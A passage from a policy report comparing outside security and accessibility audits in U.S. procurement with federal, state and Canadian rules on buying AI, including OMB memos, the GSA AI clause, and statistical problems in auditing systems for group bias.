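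But the process was slow and expensive. Cost estimates that GAO collected in 2024 ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. A vendor also usually needed an agency willing to approve its product first, and finding one was hard for a company with no federal customers. The written guidance had grown so much that FedRAMP (2025) merged nine documents on monitoring into one and cut about 100 pages.

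A redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which began in 2025, relies more on data that a service produces as it runs and less on documents written for an audit. In the first trial, 12 of 26 submissions had won approval by September 2025. That month FedRAMP finished clearing its backlog, after 144 authorizations in the fiscal year, by its own count. These figures show that the program became faster, but not whether the services it approved are secure. FedRAMP acknowledges that assessors in the second trial liked working closely with vendors but were unsure how deeply to test. AI bias auditors would face the same question, and if it were left open, the least thorough auditor could offer the lowest price.

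FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) launched a single set of rules for the program in June 2026. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that the new 20x route is now open to vendors generally, and services receive a certification class instead of the old impact level. Class D, the most demanding, is still being tested. FedRAMP has also proposed a temporary shortcut to its lowest level of approval that draws on outside security checks, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*. This would help small companies that have already paid for another certificate.

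FedRAMP changed its tests substantially but kept outside assessors. The 2022 law helps explain this, because it put the program into statute and left the technical detail to officials. Its provisions expire after five years unless Congress renews them. Agencies also depend on the results, since otherwise each would have to investigate a cloud company's security alone.

### Defense contractors: why self-assessment was not enough

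Since 2017, defense contractors have had to meet a NIST standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. The standard has 110 requirements, including two-factor login. For eight years the Defense Department mostly let contractors report their own compliance.

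Inspections showed that these reports were unreliable. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements, which led the department to create CMMC, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). A further review in 2022 found violations at all ten research contractors it examined.

The review found all ten companies in violation, but this doesn't prove that they had poor security, because the standard is strict. If an inspector checks all 110 requirements and a company has a 98% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting them all is 0.98¹¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance that ten such companies would all be in violation is roughly one in three. The review does show why the department could not take a contractor's word for full compliance.

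MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that does research for the government, drew a stronger conclusion from the break-ins at contractors since 2017. It told the department that contract terms and self-assessment were "not an effective deterrent" and that independent, in-person audits were essential. The argument is reasonable, but break-ins also happen at companies that have passed audits, and MITRE's main argument did not compare these companies with those that had not.

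Congress had told the department in the defense budget law for fiscal year 2020 to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for contractors. The department's first version drew complaints about cost and complexity, and it issued a simpler one, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). That rule has three levels:

- Level 1 covers basic contract information. The contractor assesses itself each year against 15 requirements.
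- Level 2 covers more sensitive information and all 110 requirements. An outside firm assesses the contractor every three years if the information relates to defense. Otherwise the contractor assesses itself.
- Level 3 covers the most critical information and adds 24 requirements. The government's own assessors do the testing.

Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. The department states the required level in its invitation to bid, and a company must hold that level when it receives the contract. A buyer can therefore reject an unqualified bidder before sharing any sensitive data, whereas OFCCP's ordinary reviews came after a contractor had started work.

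### The suspension of outside assessment

Self-assessment under CMMC began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessment was due to start a year later, with full coverage of defense contracts by November 2028. On 13 July 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, suspended the outside assessments and all later stages. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames "prohibitive compliance costs" for driving innovative companies out of defense work. Contractors must still meet the security requirements and assess themselves, and the government will inspect some of them.

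The department had estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000, including staff time and preparation, with about $31,000 going to the assessor. The Small Business Administration (SBA) estimates that meeting CMMC can cost up to $594,000 in total, so the assessor's fee is about 5% of the highest figure. CSIS points out that critics often confuse the cost of the assessment with the larger cost of the security measures, which contractors handling this information were already required to have. Suspending the assessment saves these contractors the larger sum only if they continue to break their contracts.

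Some small firms have better reason to complain, because main contractors had begun demanding Level 2 from subcontractors that handled no sensitive information, in case they needed to share some later. This passes the requirement further down than the rule's writers intended. A public agency could make the same mistake with bias audits by demanding one for every product that contains AI, including products that make no decisions about people.

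New bidders also have to pay for an assessment before they know whether they will win a contract, and they can't spread the cost over existing sales as established contractors can. A $102,000 assessment equals about a third of a single $300,000 contract but only 1% of $10 million in sales. The department refused to promise that it would reimburse reassessments. CSIS suggests ten-year loans for small firms and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can help.

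Assessors were in short supply. In December 2025 there were 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, while the department relied on about 200,000 companies. If one company in five needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 145 a year, or nearly three a week. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said the program needed thousands of assessors. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials intended to rely on waivers, which GAO thought could defeat the program's purpose if they became common.

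An AI mandate would also begin with too few auditors, because few firms will train them before knowing that customers must hire them. Starting with the highest-risk purchases would give firms time to train more. But CMMC had a phased schedule for that reason, and the department still abandoned it before the main stage began.

The department asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Supporters included the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government. The responses are a poor guide to public opinion, because about half of those the department summarized came from the defense industry, but they are more useful on costs. According to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a summary by a company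 that sells CMMC services, respondents often complained about software licenses, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect, not only about outside assessors' fees.

A task force has discussed bringing back outside assessment for a narrower group of contracts, but as of late October 2026 the Department of Defense had not approved any change. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes the task force's ideas as short- and medium-term steps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) questions whether the program will survive in its present form.

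Self-assessment still carries some legal risk. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites two recent settlements over false cybersecurity claims: MORSE Corp agreed to pay $4.6 million and Georgia Tech Research Corporation $875,000. The lawyers Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, warn that the suspension may increase this risk for contractors. A company that assesses itself has no outside assessor to catch an honest mistake before it signs. But penalties for false claims depend on someone discovering the falsehood, and outsiders can rarely see a contractor's login rules or a vendor's test data.

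### What separates a working test from a paper one

Section 508 has a settled standard, which makes testing possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. Without a standard, independent auditors can reach different answers from the same data, as happened in New York. Standards also become outdated. NIST issued a new version of its contractor requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the old one, partly because updating the training and exams could take a year. The department's technology chief, Kirsten Davies, objects that CMMC relies too much on assessments at a single point in time. FedRAMP's move toward continuous data addresses that objection better than a return to self-assessment would, because a self-assessment also describes a single point in time.

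As in New York, the company under test usually chooses and pays the outside tester. CMMC limits this conflict of interest through an accreditation body, The Cyber AB, which approves assessment firms, enforces a code of conduct and hears appeals. Government inspectors also check the security of each firm's computers before it can start work, but this reveals little about how strictly the firm will judge a client. For FedRAMP, Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* reports that assessors must complete at least two assessments every two years to keep their recognition. This keeps them in practice, but it also gives a new firm a reason to please its first customers. A buyer could reduce the conflict by assigning the auditor and charging the vendor a fixed fee, or by retesting a sample of products that have passed.

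Assessors defend outside testing partly because they sell it. The Cyber AB told the department that its private, market-based system was the opposite of bureaucracy. *Reforming CMMC RFI*, by the assessment firm Redspin, more modestly proposes reserving independent checks for the riskiest information and contracts. Redspin would lose some business under this plan, which makes its advice more credible, but it would lose more under a permanent suspension.

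Three programs are too few to prove which feature matters most, and none of this evidence compares the security or accessibility of similar products with and without outside tests. The clearest pattern is that agencies take more care when a failure would hurt them. A leak from a cloud service exposes the agency's own records, and the agency must answer for it. When a website doesn't work with a screen reader, a blind person loses access, and the agency may never hear about it.

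The Defense Department badly wanted secure contractors, but it suspended the audits when they conflicted with its aims of having more suppliers and buying faster. An agency buying software to score benefit claims would have a weaker reason to insist on testing, because a biased score harms the claimants rather than the agency.

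## Rules for buying AI and what agencies do with them

The main federal rules for buying AI do not require an independent bias audit. An agency must test any system it uses that affects people's rights, but an official at the same agency can waive the test. Since October 2026, a standard contract clause has also mentioned bias, but it covers only large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, and it stems from an order about political slant. Some states and Canada require more, though their agencies also have considerable influence over which systems the rules cover.

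### Bias duties that lasted four months

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issues memos that set rules for how agencies use AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls such memos "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into procedures. A memo binds agencies, but the next administration can replace it as easily as it can replace an executive order.

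OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) was the memo closest to the proposal for bias audits. It applied to AI that agencies built or bought, and it set extra duties for "rights-impacting" systems, such as those that help decide who receives benefits. From 1 December 2024, an agency had to test such a system under realistic conditions and check whether its performance differed significantly between demographic groups. If the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for decisions.

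An office that had not helped develop the system had to evaluate it. That office could still belong to the agency and answer to the leaders who wanted the system, so it was less independent than an outside auditor. Each agency's Chief AI Officer could also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work.

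M-24-10 required the test before an agency used the system, not before it signed the contract. An agency that found a disparity after signing would have had to get a waiver or leave the product unused. OMB dealt with purchasing in a second memo, M-24-18, whose contract terms applied to invitations to bid issued from 23 March 2025. The Trump administration replaced both memos on 3 April. By then, agencies had been required to make the group comparisons for four months and to use the purchasing terms for eleven days, which is too little time to judge either.

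### What the 2025 memos kept

The replacements were M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

OMB's new memo on use, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), kept more of the old memo than that announcement might suggest. It merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single "high-impact" category. According to the consulting firm ML Strategies, this includes AI whose output is the basis for decisions about civil rights, health and safety, or access to things like housing, credit and employment. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, assess its likely effects and arrange an independent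 review, though the reviewer can again come from inside the agency.

Agencies no longer have an explicit duty to compare demographic groups. The assessment must still consider civil rights, and the memo tells agencies to mitigate unlawful discrimination. But an agency could write a paragraph on civil rights without calculating an error rate for any group. A system's overall error rate can look acceptable even when the rate for one group is much higher. If a system wrongly rejects 2% of 9,000 eligible claimants in one group and 12% of 1,000 in another, its overall error rate is 3%.

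Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The Chief AI Officer still grants waivers, and the law-firm summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* notes that the agency must publish them. The officer must also promote AI within the agency. Before 1978, purchasing agencies inspected their own contractors and faced much the same conflict.

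M-25-22, which covers purchases, requires contracts that let the agency regularly monitor and evaluate the AI system, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The memo only encourages agencies to require vendors to assess their systems regularly. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, reads the memo as requiring independent evaluation of AI purchases. Even on that reading, neither 2025 memo requires a vendor to provide an outside auditor's report on group disparities before the sale.

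Congress had given OMB little reason to keep the group comparisons. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory bias, but did not require agencies to test for bias. By contrast, a 2022 statute requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems, and that requirement remained in force after the change of president.

### Executive Order 14319 and "unbiased" AI

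Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for LLMs that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires an LLM to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be nonpartisan and not slant its answers toward an ideology. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example.

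In M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB told agencies how to apply the principles. The memo restates the second principle without mentioning DEI. It covers every LLM an agency buys, for any use, except national security systems and models available under a free, open-source license. It has no waiver procedure. Every new contract for an LLM must contain terms on the principles.

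The memo asks for two levels of information. At a minimum, the vendor must supply:

- its policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary document about the model, system or data;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more can ask how the vendor tested its model for bias and what the results were. OMB's example of such a test is "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". The agency can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with any non-federal government's regulations. A vendor that adjusted its model to meet a state's discrimination rules might therefore have to tell a federal agency that distrusts such adjustments.

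In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that the memo leaves vendors to evaluate themselves, and that they can tune their models to do well on popular tests. The memo also sets no minimum level of detail for the summary document. For example, Hickok found that xAI's document for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". An agency that asked for no more than the memo requires could buy that model without seeing any bias test.

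Agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable, but OMB says they should do so before extending a contract at the latest. Hickok also says that existing contracts are exempt, which slightly overstates the gap. Still, a company with a long first term could operate for a year or more under the old terms.

| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Rights-impacting AI, bought or built | High-impact AI, bought or built | LLMs that agencies buy |
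| Subject of the test | Performance, including differences between groups | Performance and effects on civil rights | Truthfulness and political neutrality |
| Who tests | The agency | The agency | The vendor, if the agency asks for results |
| Who can waive it | The agency's Chief AI Officer | The agency's Chief AI Officer | No waiver procedure |
| Status in late 2026 | Replaced in April 2025 | In force | Expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it |

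M-26-04 gives agencies a stronger remedy than the other two memos do. Agencies should label its requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to cancel the contract of a vendor that refuses to fix a problem. The label would probably also help the government in a False Claims Act case.

### Neutral answers and equal treatment

A politically neutral model can still treat groups unequally. Suppose a vendor tests an LLM for neutrality by requesting 200 speeches for each side across various political disputes, and the model passes because it declines four requests on each side. An agency then uses it to read letters from benefit claimants and recommend which claims need extra checks. The model flags 50 of 1,000 eligible claimants who write fluent English and 150 of 1,000 eligible claimants who learned English as adults. The second group is three times as likely to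 have its payments delayed, a difference that the speech test could not detect.

The reverse can also happen. An LLM might flag 100 claimants in each group but decline 40 requests for speeches on one side and four on the other. A citizen who used it to learn about an election would have good reason to complain, although nobody would be denied a benefit because of race or national origin.

The two tests also need different data. A tester can invent political questions and run them in an afternoon. An auditor comparing groups needs records of real or realistic claimants that include each claimant's group and the correct decision in each case. Vendors are therefore likely to offer the political test when a contract mentions bias without defining it.

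The two aims might conflict. A vendor that retrained its model to stop flagging immigrants' letters would be correcting an error, and most people would not call that ideology. But a cautious company lawyer, reading an order that named DEI as a forbidden influence, might advise against documenting any change made for the sake of one group.

For someone worried about benefit decisions, the rules also focus on the wrong products. M-26-04 requires an agency buying a chatbot to put terms on bias in the contract, even if the chatbot only explains the agency's parking policy. Many fraud-scoring systems are statistical models that produce a number rather than text. Agencies may extend M-26-04's requirements to these models but don't have to, and an agency that doesn't relies on M-25-21 and its own testing.

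### The GSA clause from March to October 2026

GSA, the central purchasing agency, turned these policies into a standard contract clause, 552.239-7001. It drafted the clause three times and changed the wording on bias each time.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026) required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles, and again named DEI as an example of dogma. GSA could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks and keep them secret. Contractors also had to provide, on request, what they knew about their system's biases and any information the agency needed for its impact assessment under M-25-21. This disclosure requirement could have helped agencies test for unequal treatment, because they often depend on vendors for such information.

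GSA also proposed that contractors make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new version of a model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one. An agency could have used that time to repeat its tests, which would have partly solved the problem of a system changing after its audit.

Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft was narrower in most respects but stricter on bias. The draft removed the words "commercial efforts", so a contractor had to ensure that the LLM complied. It also dropped the reference to DEI. GSA would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it used the results to act against a contractor for biased AI. GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until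 3 August.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Civil liberties groups disliked the same provisions for different reasons. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that GSA officials asked for specific suggestions they could act on at a public session on 14 July, and used several in the final version.

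| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | AI that contractors supply or use for a contract | LLMs that process government data | LLM products the government buys, if they handle its data |
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles | Ensure that the LLM follows them | "Reasonable efforts" to make answers factual and objective |
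| Government's own tests | Allowed at any time | Allowed at any time | Allowed |
| Liability for removing a failed system | Reasonable costs | Capped by the contracting officer | Capped at 25% of the order |

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it no longer includes the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and mostly omits the phrase "unbiased AI principles". If the government asks, a contractor must still provide its testing methods related to the principles, but it has to look up the principles in M-26-04 because the clause no longer lists them.

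The government also kept the right to run automated assessments of "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that testing models for bias is a good idea but that nobody knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the clause to put political pressure on a vendor, though less easily than under the drafts.

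For supporters of bias audits, this right to test is the most useful part of the clause. Unlike New York City's auditors, GSA's testers don't depend on clients for business. If GSA keeps its benchmarks secret, vendors can't tune their models to pass them. But the clause does not require anyone to run a test, and federal agencies have often failed to check the accessibility of products they were free to examine. The clause also does not define bias, so an agency could spend its whole testing budget on political questions.

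Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias in the system's output. This requirement covers changes that a single test before purchase would miss, but a vendor that doesn't measure its error rates for different groups will have nothing to report.

The financial penalty under the new clause can be tiny. Hickok writes that in September 2025, xAI agreed to supply Grok to federal agencies for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. If an agency canceled an order at that price for cause, xAI would owe at most about ten cents toward the cost of removing the system. The agency's main leverage is its right under the clause to suspend the product at any time, because being shut out of federal work would cost a large AI company far more than the penalty.

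Prime contractors must pass GSA's AI clause down to subcontractors that design, build, deploy or run an LLM that handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause does not apply to LLMs that contractors use only on their own internal systems. This flow-down is narrower than the one under Executive Order 11246 and avoids the excessive flow-down that small defense suppliers complained of under CMMC.

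GSA issued the clause as a "deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before the formal process of writing a regulation. GSA (2026) told its purchasing staff in April that they must follow deviations instead of the published regulation. Staff may choose to add the clause to existing contracts. GSA scheduled it for the 6 November update of the Multiple Award Schedule, the long-term contracts through which agencies order commercial products at agreed prices. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that an earlier update, planned for June, carried the terms of Executive Order 14398 and did not list the AI clause.

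A deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or replaces it with a regulation. It is the easiest of these instruments to cancel because GSA can withdraw it without a president's signature or a public comment period.

### What agencies have disclosed

Outsiders can check agencies' use of AI mainly through the inventories, which have often been late or incomplete. In December 2023, GAO found that 20 agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses. Only five had given complete information for every use, and the other 15 inventories had gaps or errors.

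The 2024 inventories were better, because M-24-10 required agencies to identify rights-impacting systems and describe the risk of inequitable outcomes. Hickok reports that by early 2025 the inventories listed 2,133 uses outside the military and intelligence agencies. They also showed that few systems had met the new standards on time. In OMB's first count, in December 2024, agencies had received extensions of up to a year for about 90% of the roughly 230 uses that they said affected rights or safety, and the rules ended before most of these extensions expired.

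Soon after Trump returned to office, officials removed the inventory from the AI.gov website. M-25-21 still required yearly inventories, but the November 2025 deadline passed without any new ones. In March 2026, when Hickok was writing, some agencies had published theirs, but the combined list was still incomplete. A long government shutdown in autumn 2025 probably caused part of the delay. It may also have delayed M-26-04, which came out three weeks after the 120-day deadline in Executive Order 14319.

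There was no such excuse for earlier delays. According to Hickok, OMB was supposed to issue its first guidance on federal AI by June 2021 but did not do so until 2024. The government can debar contractors that break its rules, but it cannot use that penalty when OMB misses a deadline.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list every high-impact use individually. This should show which systems need a test, but only if agencies classify them correctly. A system counts as high-impact when its output is a main basis for a decision, so an agency can argue that a system isn't high-impact because staff make the decision and the software only advises them. New York City's employers avoided bias audits with the same argument.

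### AI that arrives without a tender

A rule that applies only when a government invites bids will miss AI that the government obtains in other ways. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI purchases in seven cities. It reports that cities often acquire AI without a formal competition. A department may accept a free trial or make a purchase too small to need bids. A vendor may also add AI to software that the city already uses, without the city ever deciding to buy it.

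These routes are a problem for any purchasing rule, but they weakened Executive Order 11246 less because a contractor's duties covered the whole company. A bias audit applies to a particular product, so an update sent to thousands of customers overnight could make an ordinary case-management program start ranking claimants without a new contract to trigger the audit.

The final GSA clause closes part of this gap. The June draft left out LLMs inside common products such as word processors, but the final version covers document and productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature. Price thresholds are harder to fix. A rule that exempted contracts below $50,000 would exempt a chatbot priced at 42 cents, however many people it affected. The number of people an AI system is used to judge would be a better threshold than its price.

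Federal agencies often get LLMs through a reseller or as part of a larger product, and OMB acknowledges in M-26-04 that the information they can obtain then depends on the original developer's cooperation. A reseller with 15 employees can't commission a serious audit of a model it has no right to inspect. A purchasing rule would work better if the developer could have its model audited once and let every reseller use the result, as cloud companies do with their security assessments under FedRAMP. Each agency would still need to test how the finished product treats its own claimants.

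Public buyers seem willing to accept stricter rules. Hickok interviewed more than 20 procurement professionals in different agencies and jurisdictions, and they agreed that evaluations should be independent and that vendors should disclose risks before the sale. People who volunteer for an interview about AI safeguards may care about them more than most of their colleagues, and buyers who want independent evaluations may not be willing to pay for them. Still, the interviews are some evidence that buyers would not resist audits as a needless burden.

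### State and Canadian rules

A 2023 Connecticut law resembles the proposal more closely than any of the federal memos do. State agencies may not start using an AI system, whether bought or built, until someone has assessed whether it will cause unlawful discrimination or disparate impact. The state's Department of Administrative Services must keep checking systems already in use. Unlike federal rules, the law gives these later checks to a department other than the one using the system, though it doesn't require an outside auditor.

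California also passed a law in 2023 requiring its Department of Technology to list the "high-risk" automated systems that state agencies use. In 2025 the news site CalMatters reported that the agencies had told the department they had none. This is hard to believe. During the pandemic, the state's unemployment office stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a vendor's software had marked as suspicious, and the state's Legislative Analyst later found that about 600,000 of them were legitimate. Corrections officials also used software to score people's risk of reoffending. Agencies may have reasoned that such systems weren't high-risk because staff made the final decisions. If an audit rule let agencies classify their own systems, they could exempt all of them in the same way.

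Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stronger law in New York State in December 2024. It required state agencies to assess automated systems for bias and reassess them at least every two years. Amendments passed two months later, before those duties began, shifted the law toward an inventory of AI systems and the disclosure of hiring tools. The timing resembles Colorado's, but New York was cutting back duties on itself rather than on private companies.

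Canada has the longest experience with such rules. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal systems that make or help make administrative decisions about people. Before using one, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the system from level I (little impact) to level IV (very high impact), and publish the result. It must also test its data for unintended bias. Systems above level I need review by outside experts or other qualified people, so scrutiny depends on what the system does rather than its price.

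Few departments have published an assessment. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University and colleagues released a register of about 300 uses of AI by Canadian public bodies. At the time, the federal website held fewer than 30 assessments. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because many of the 300 systems did not make decisions about individuals, some predated the directive, and others belonged to bodies outside its scope. But the public can't tell why a department has published nothing, a weakness the directive shares with New York City's law on hiring software.

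## Differences between inspecting an employer and testing a purchased AI system

Testing an AI system is easier than inspecting an employer in one important way, because a tester can run the same case through the software twice and change only the claimant's name. But the vendor controls only part of what happens to the people the system assesses, and a system can pass one reasonable test of fairness while failing another. Federal law doesn't forbid agencies from measuring results by group, although since 2025 the government has removed many of their reasons for doing so. Changing a system to narrow a gap between groups is legally riskier than measuring one, and the risk depends on the kind of change.

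### One product, many ways of using it

OFCCP held employers responsible for things they mostly controlled, such as where they advertised and whom they interviewed. An AI vendor controls less; for example, an agency that buys fraud-detection software supplies the claimants' records, sets the score at which the software flags a claim, and decides how staff handle flagged claims.

Suppose the software flags 10% of men and 10% of women, so an auditor who tests only the product finds no difference in flag rates. If caseworkers then dismiss half of the flags on men but only a fifth of those on women, the agency stops payments to 5% of men and 8% of women.

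The contractor rules avoided this problem because a count of the workforce reflects every step that led to it. The equivalent for AI is a count of final decisions, including those that staff made, which requires auditing the agency as well as the vendor. Executive Order 11246 offers little guidance on auditing the agency because a government cannot debar itself as it can a contractor.

Testing a product is a better way to find causes than inspecting an employer. OFCCP could not tell from a shortfall of women in a job group whether the firm was rejecting qualified women, and it could not make the firm repeat last year's hiring with different applicants. An auditor of a hiring tool can run 1,000 applications through it, change only the names, and run them again. If the scores fall, the change of names caused the drop.

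This kind of test can still miss a system that applies one rule to everyone but makes more mistakes about some groups. For example, software that treats two part-time jobs as a sign of fraud will wrongly flag more people in any group whose members often work that way. To find these errors, an auditor needs real cases and the correct answer for each.

### Measures of fairness that conflict

Contractors compared their workforces with one main benchmark, availability. Someone auditing an AI system has several to choose from, and these can lead to opposite conclusions when groups have different base rates, meaning that what the system is looking for is more common in some groups than in others.

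Suppose a system looks for faulty benefit claims, and 100 of 1,000 claims are faulty in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B. The table has a "confusion matrix", which sorts the system's decisions by whether they were right or wrong, and four rates below it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Faulty claims missed | 20 | 60 |
| Correct claims flagged | 90 | 70 |
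| Correct claims left alone | 810 | 630 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 17% | 31% |
| Share of faulty claims flagged (catch rate) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of correct claims flagged (false-flag rate) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that were right | 47% | 77% |

The vendor and lawyers for each group can all read the same table correctly and still disagree about whether the system is fair. The vendor can say it is fair because it makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. A lawyer for group B can reply that group B's members are almost twice as likely as group A's to face an investigation. A lawyer for group A can object that more than half of the flags on group A's members are wrong, compared with less than a quarter in group B.

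Fixing one of these differences creates another. If the agency raises the cutoff for group B until it flags only 170 claims there, as in group A, it might flag 150 faulty claims and 20 correct ones. It would then catch half of the faulty claims in group B and 80% of those in group A. An honest claimant would have a 3% chance of being flagged in group B and a 10% chance in group A.

Some simple algebra shows why no design can satisfy everyone. Let *p* be the base rate and *r* the share of flags that are right. Correct flags make up *p* × catch rate of all claims, and there are (1 − *r*)/*r* wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of claims that are correct, 1 − *p*, gives:

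false-flag rate = catch rate × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)/*r*

If the vendor makes the catch rate 80% and the share of flags that are correct 60% in both groups, the false-flag rate has to be about 6% in group A and 23% in group B. As long as the base rates differ and the system wrongly flags some people, these three rates can't all be equal across the two groups.

The base rates may also be wrong. Suppose each group files 1,000 claims and 200 of them are faulty, but investigators checked every claim from group B and only half of those from group A. Their records would show 200 faulty claims in group B and 100 in group A, and a system trained on them would rate group B as the greater risk. Past discrimination distorted availability figures in a similar way.

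Contractors had a single benchmark because the Labor Department chose one. An agency buying an AI system can do the same by choosing the error it most wants to limit. For a fraud check, that is probably the false-flag rate, because each false flag delays money that someone is owed. For a program that offers extra help to struggling students, it is the share of struggling students the system overlooks. The agency should choose before vendors bid, or each vendor will report whichever measure makes its product look best. Fairness measures can conflict, which is a good reason to distrust any certificate that calls a system "fair", but an agency can still set a limit on one kind of error.

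### Too few people and missing labels

Suppose an audit covers 100 people in each group, and the system approves 50% of one group and 40% of the other. The impact ratio is 0.80, exactly at the four-fifths line. The standard error of the gap is:

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.07

The ten-point gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 points in favor of the group with the lower approval rate to 24 points against it, so the audit can't distinguish a fair system from a very unfair one.

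If the true gap is ten points, an audit of this size has only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 385 people per group. Detecting differences in rare errors takes more people. An auditor needs about 1,140 eligible people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a system wrongly rejects 2% of eligible people in one group and 4% in the other. Someone also has to establish that all of them were eligible, which would take one person more than a year if each file takes an hour to recheck.

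A state benefits office has enough claims for such a test, far more than the few dozen employees in many contractors' job groups. A small town has too few claims and could combine its data with other towns', but New York's published audits showed that pooled figures may reveal little about any one user.

Employers could also usually ask workers their race and sex, while an agency may never have asked its claimants. An auditor can survey volunteers or estimate race from names and addresses, but mistakes in these estimates make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size and the method classifies 80% of each correctly. People from the other group then make up 20% of each estimated group, and a true gap of ten percentage points appears as six.

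The federal government is moving away from collecting demographic data even about employees. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 in July to propose ending the EEO-1 report. The commission argued that the report is unnecessary for enforcing the law and may promote discrimination. Most of the studies of Executive Order 11246 relied on these reports, so if the proposal takes effect, researchers will find it much harder to learn what happened to contractors' workforces after the order ended.

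### Updates and yearly plans

A yearly plan could keep up with a contractor's workforce because it changed slowly, but a vendor can change a model overnight. If each of 12 updates a year has an independent 5% chance of creating a serious gap, the chance of at least one such gap is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A system can also get worse without an update, for example when a factory closes and many people apply for benefits for the first time at once.

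Once an auditor has built the test, though, repeating it takes little work. The auditor can run the same cases through each new version of the system before the agency starts using it. A vendor that finds a faulty rule in its software can also remove it the same week, whereas a contractor that met its placement goals exactly might need six or seven years to close half of a shortfall.

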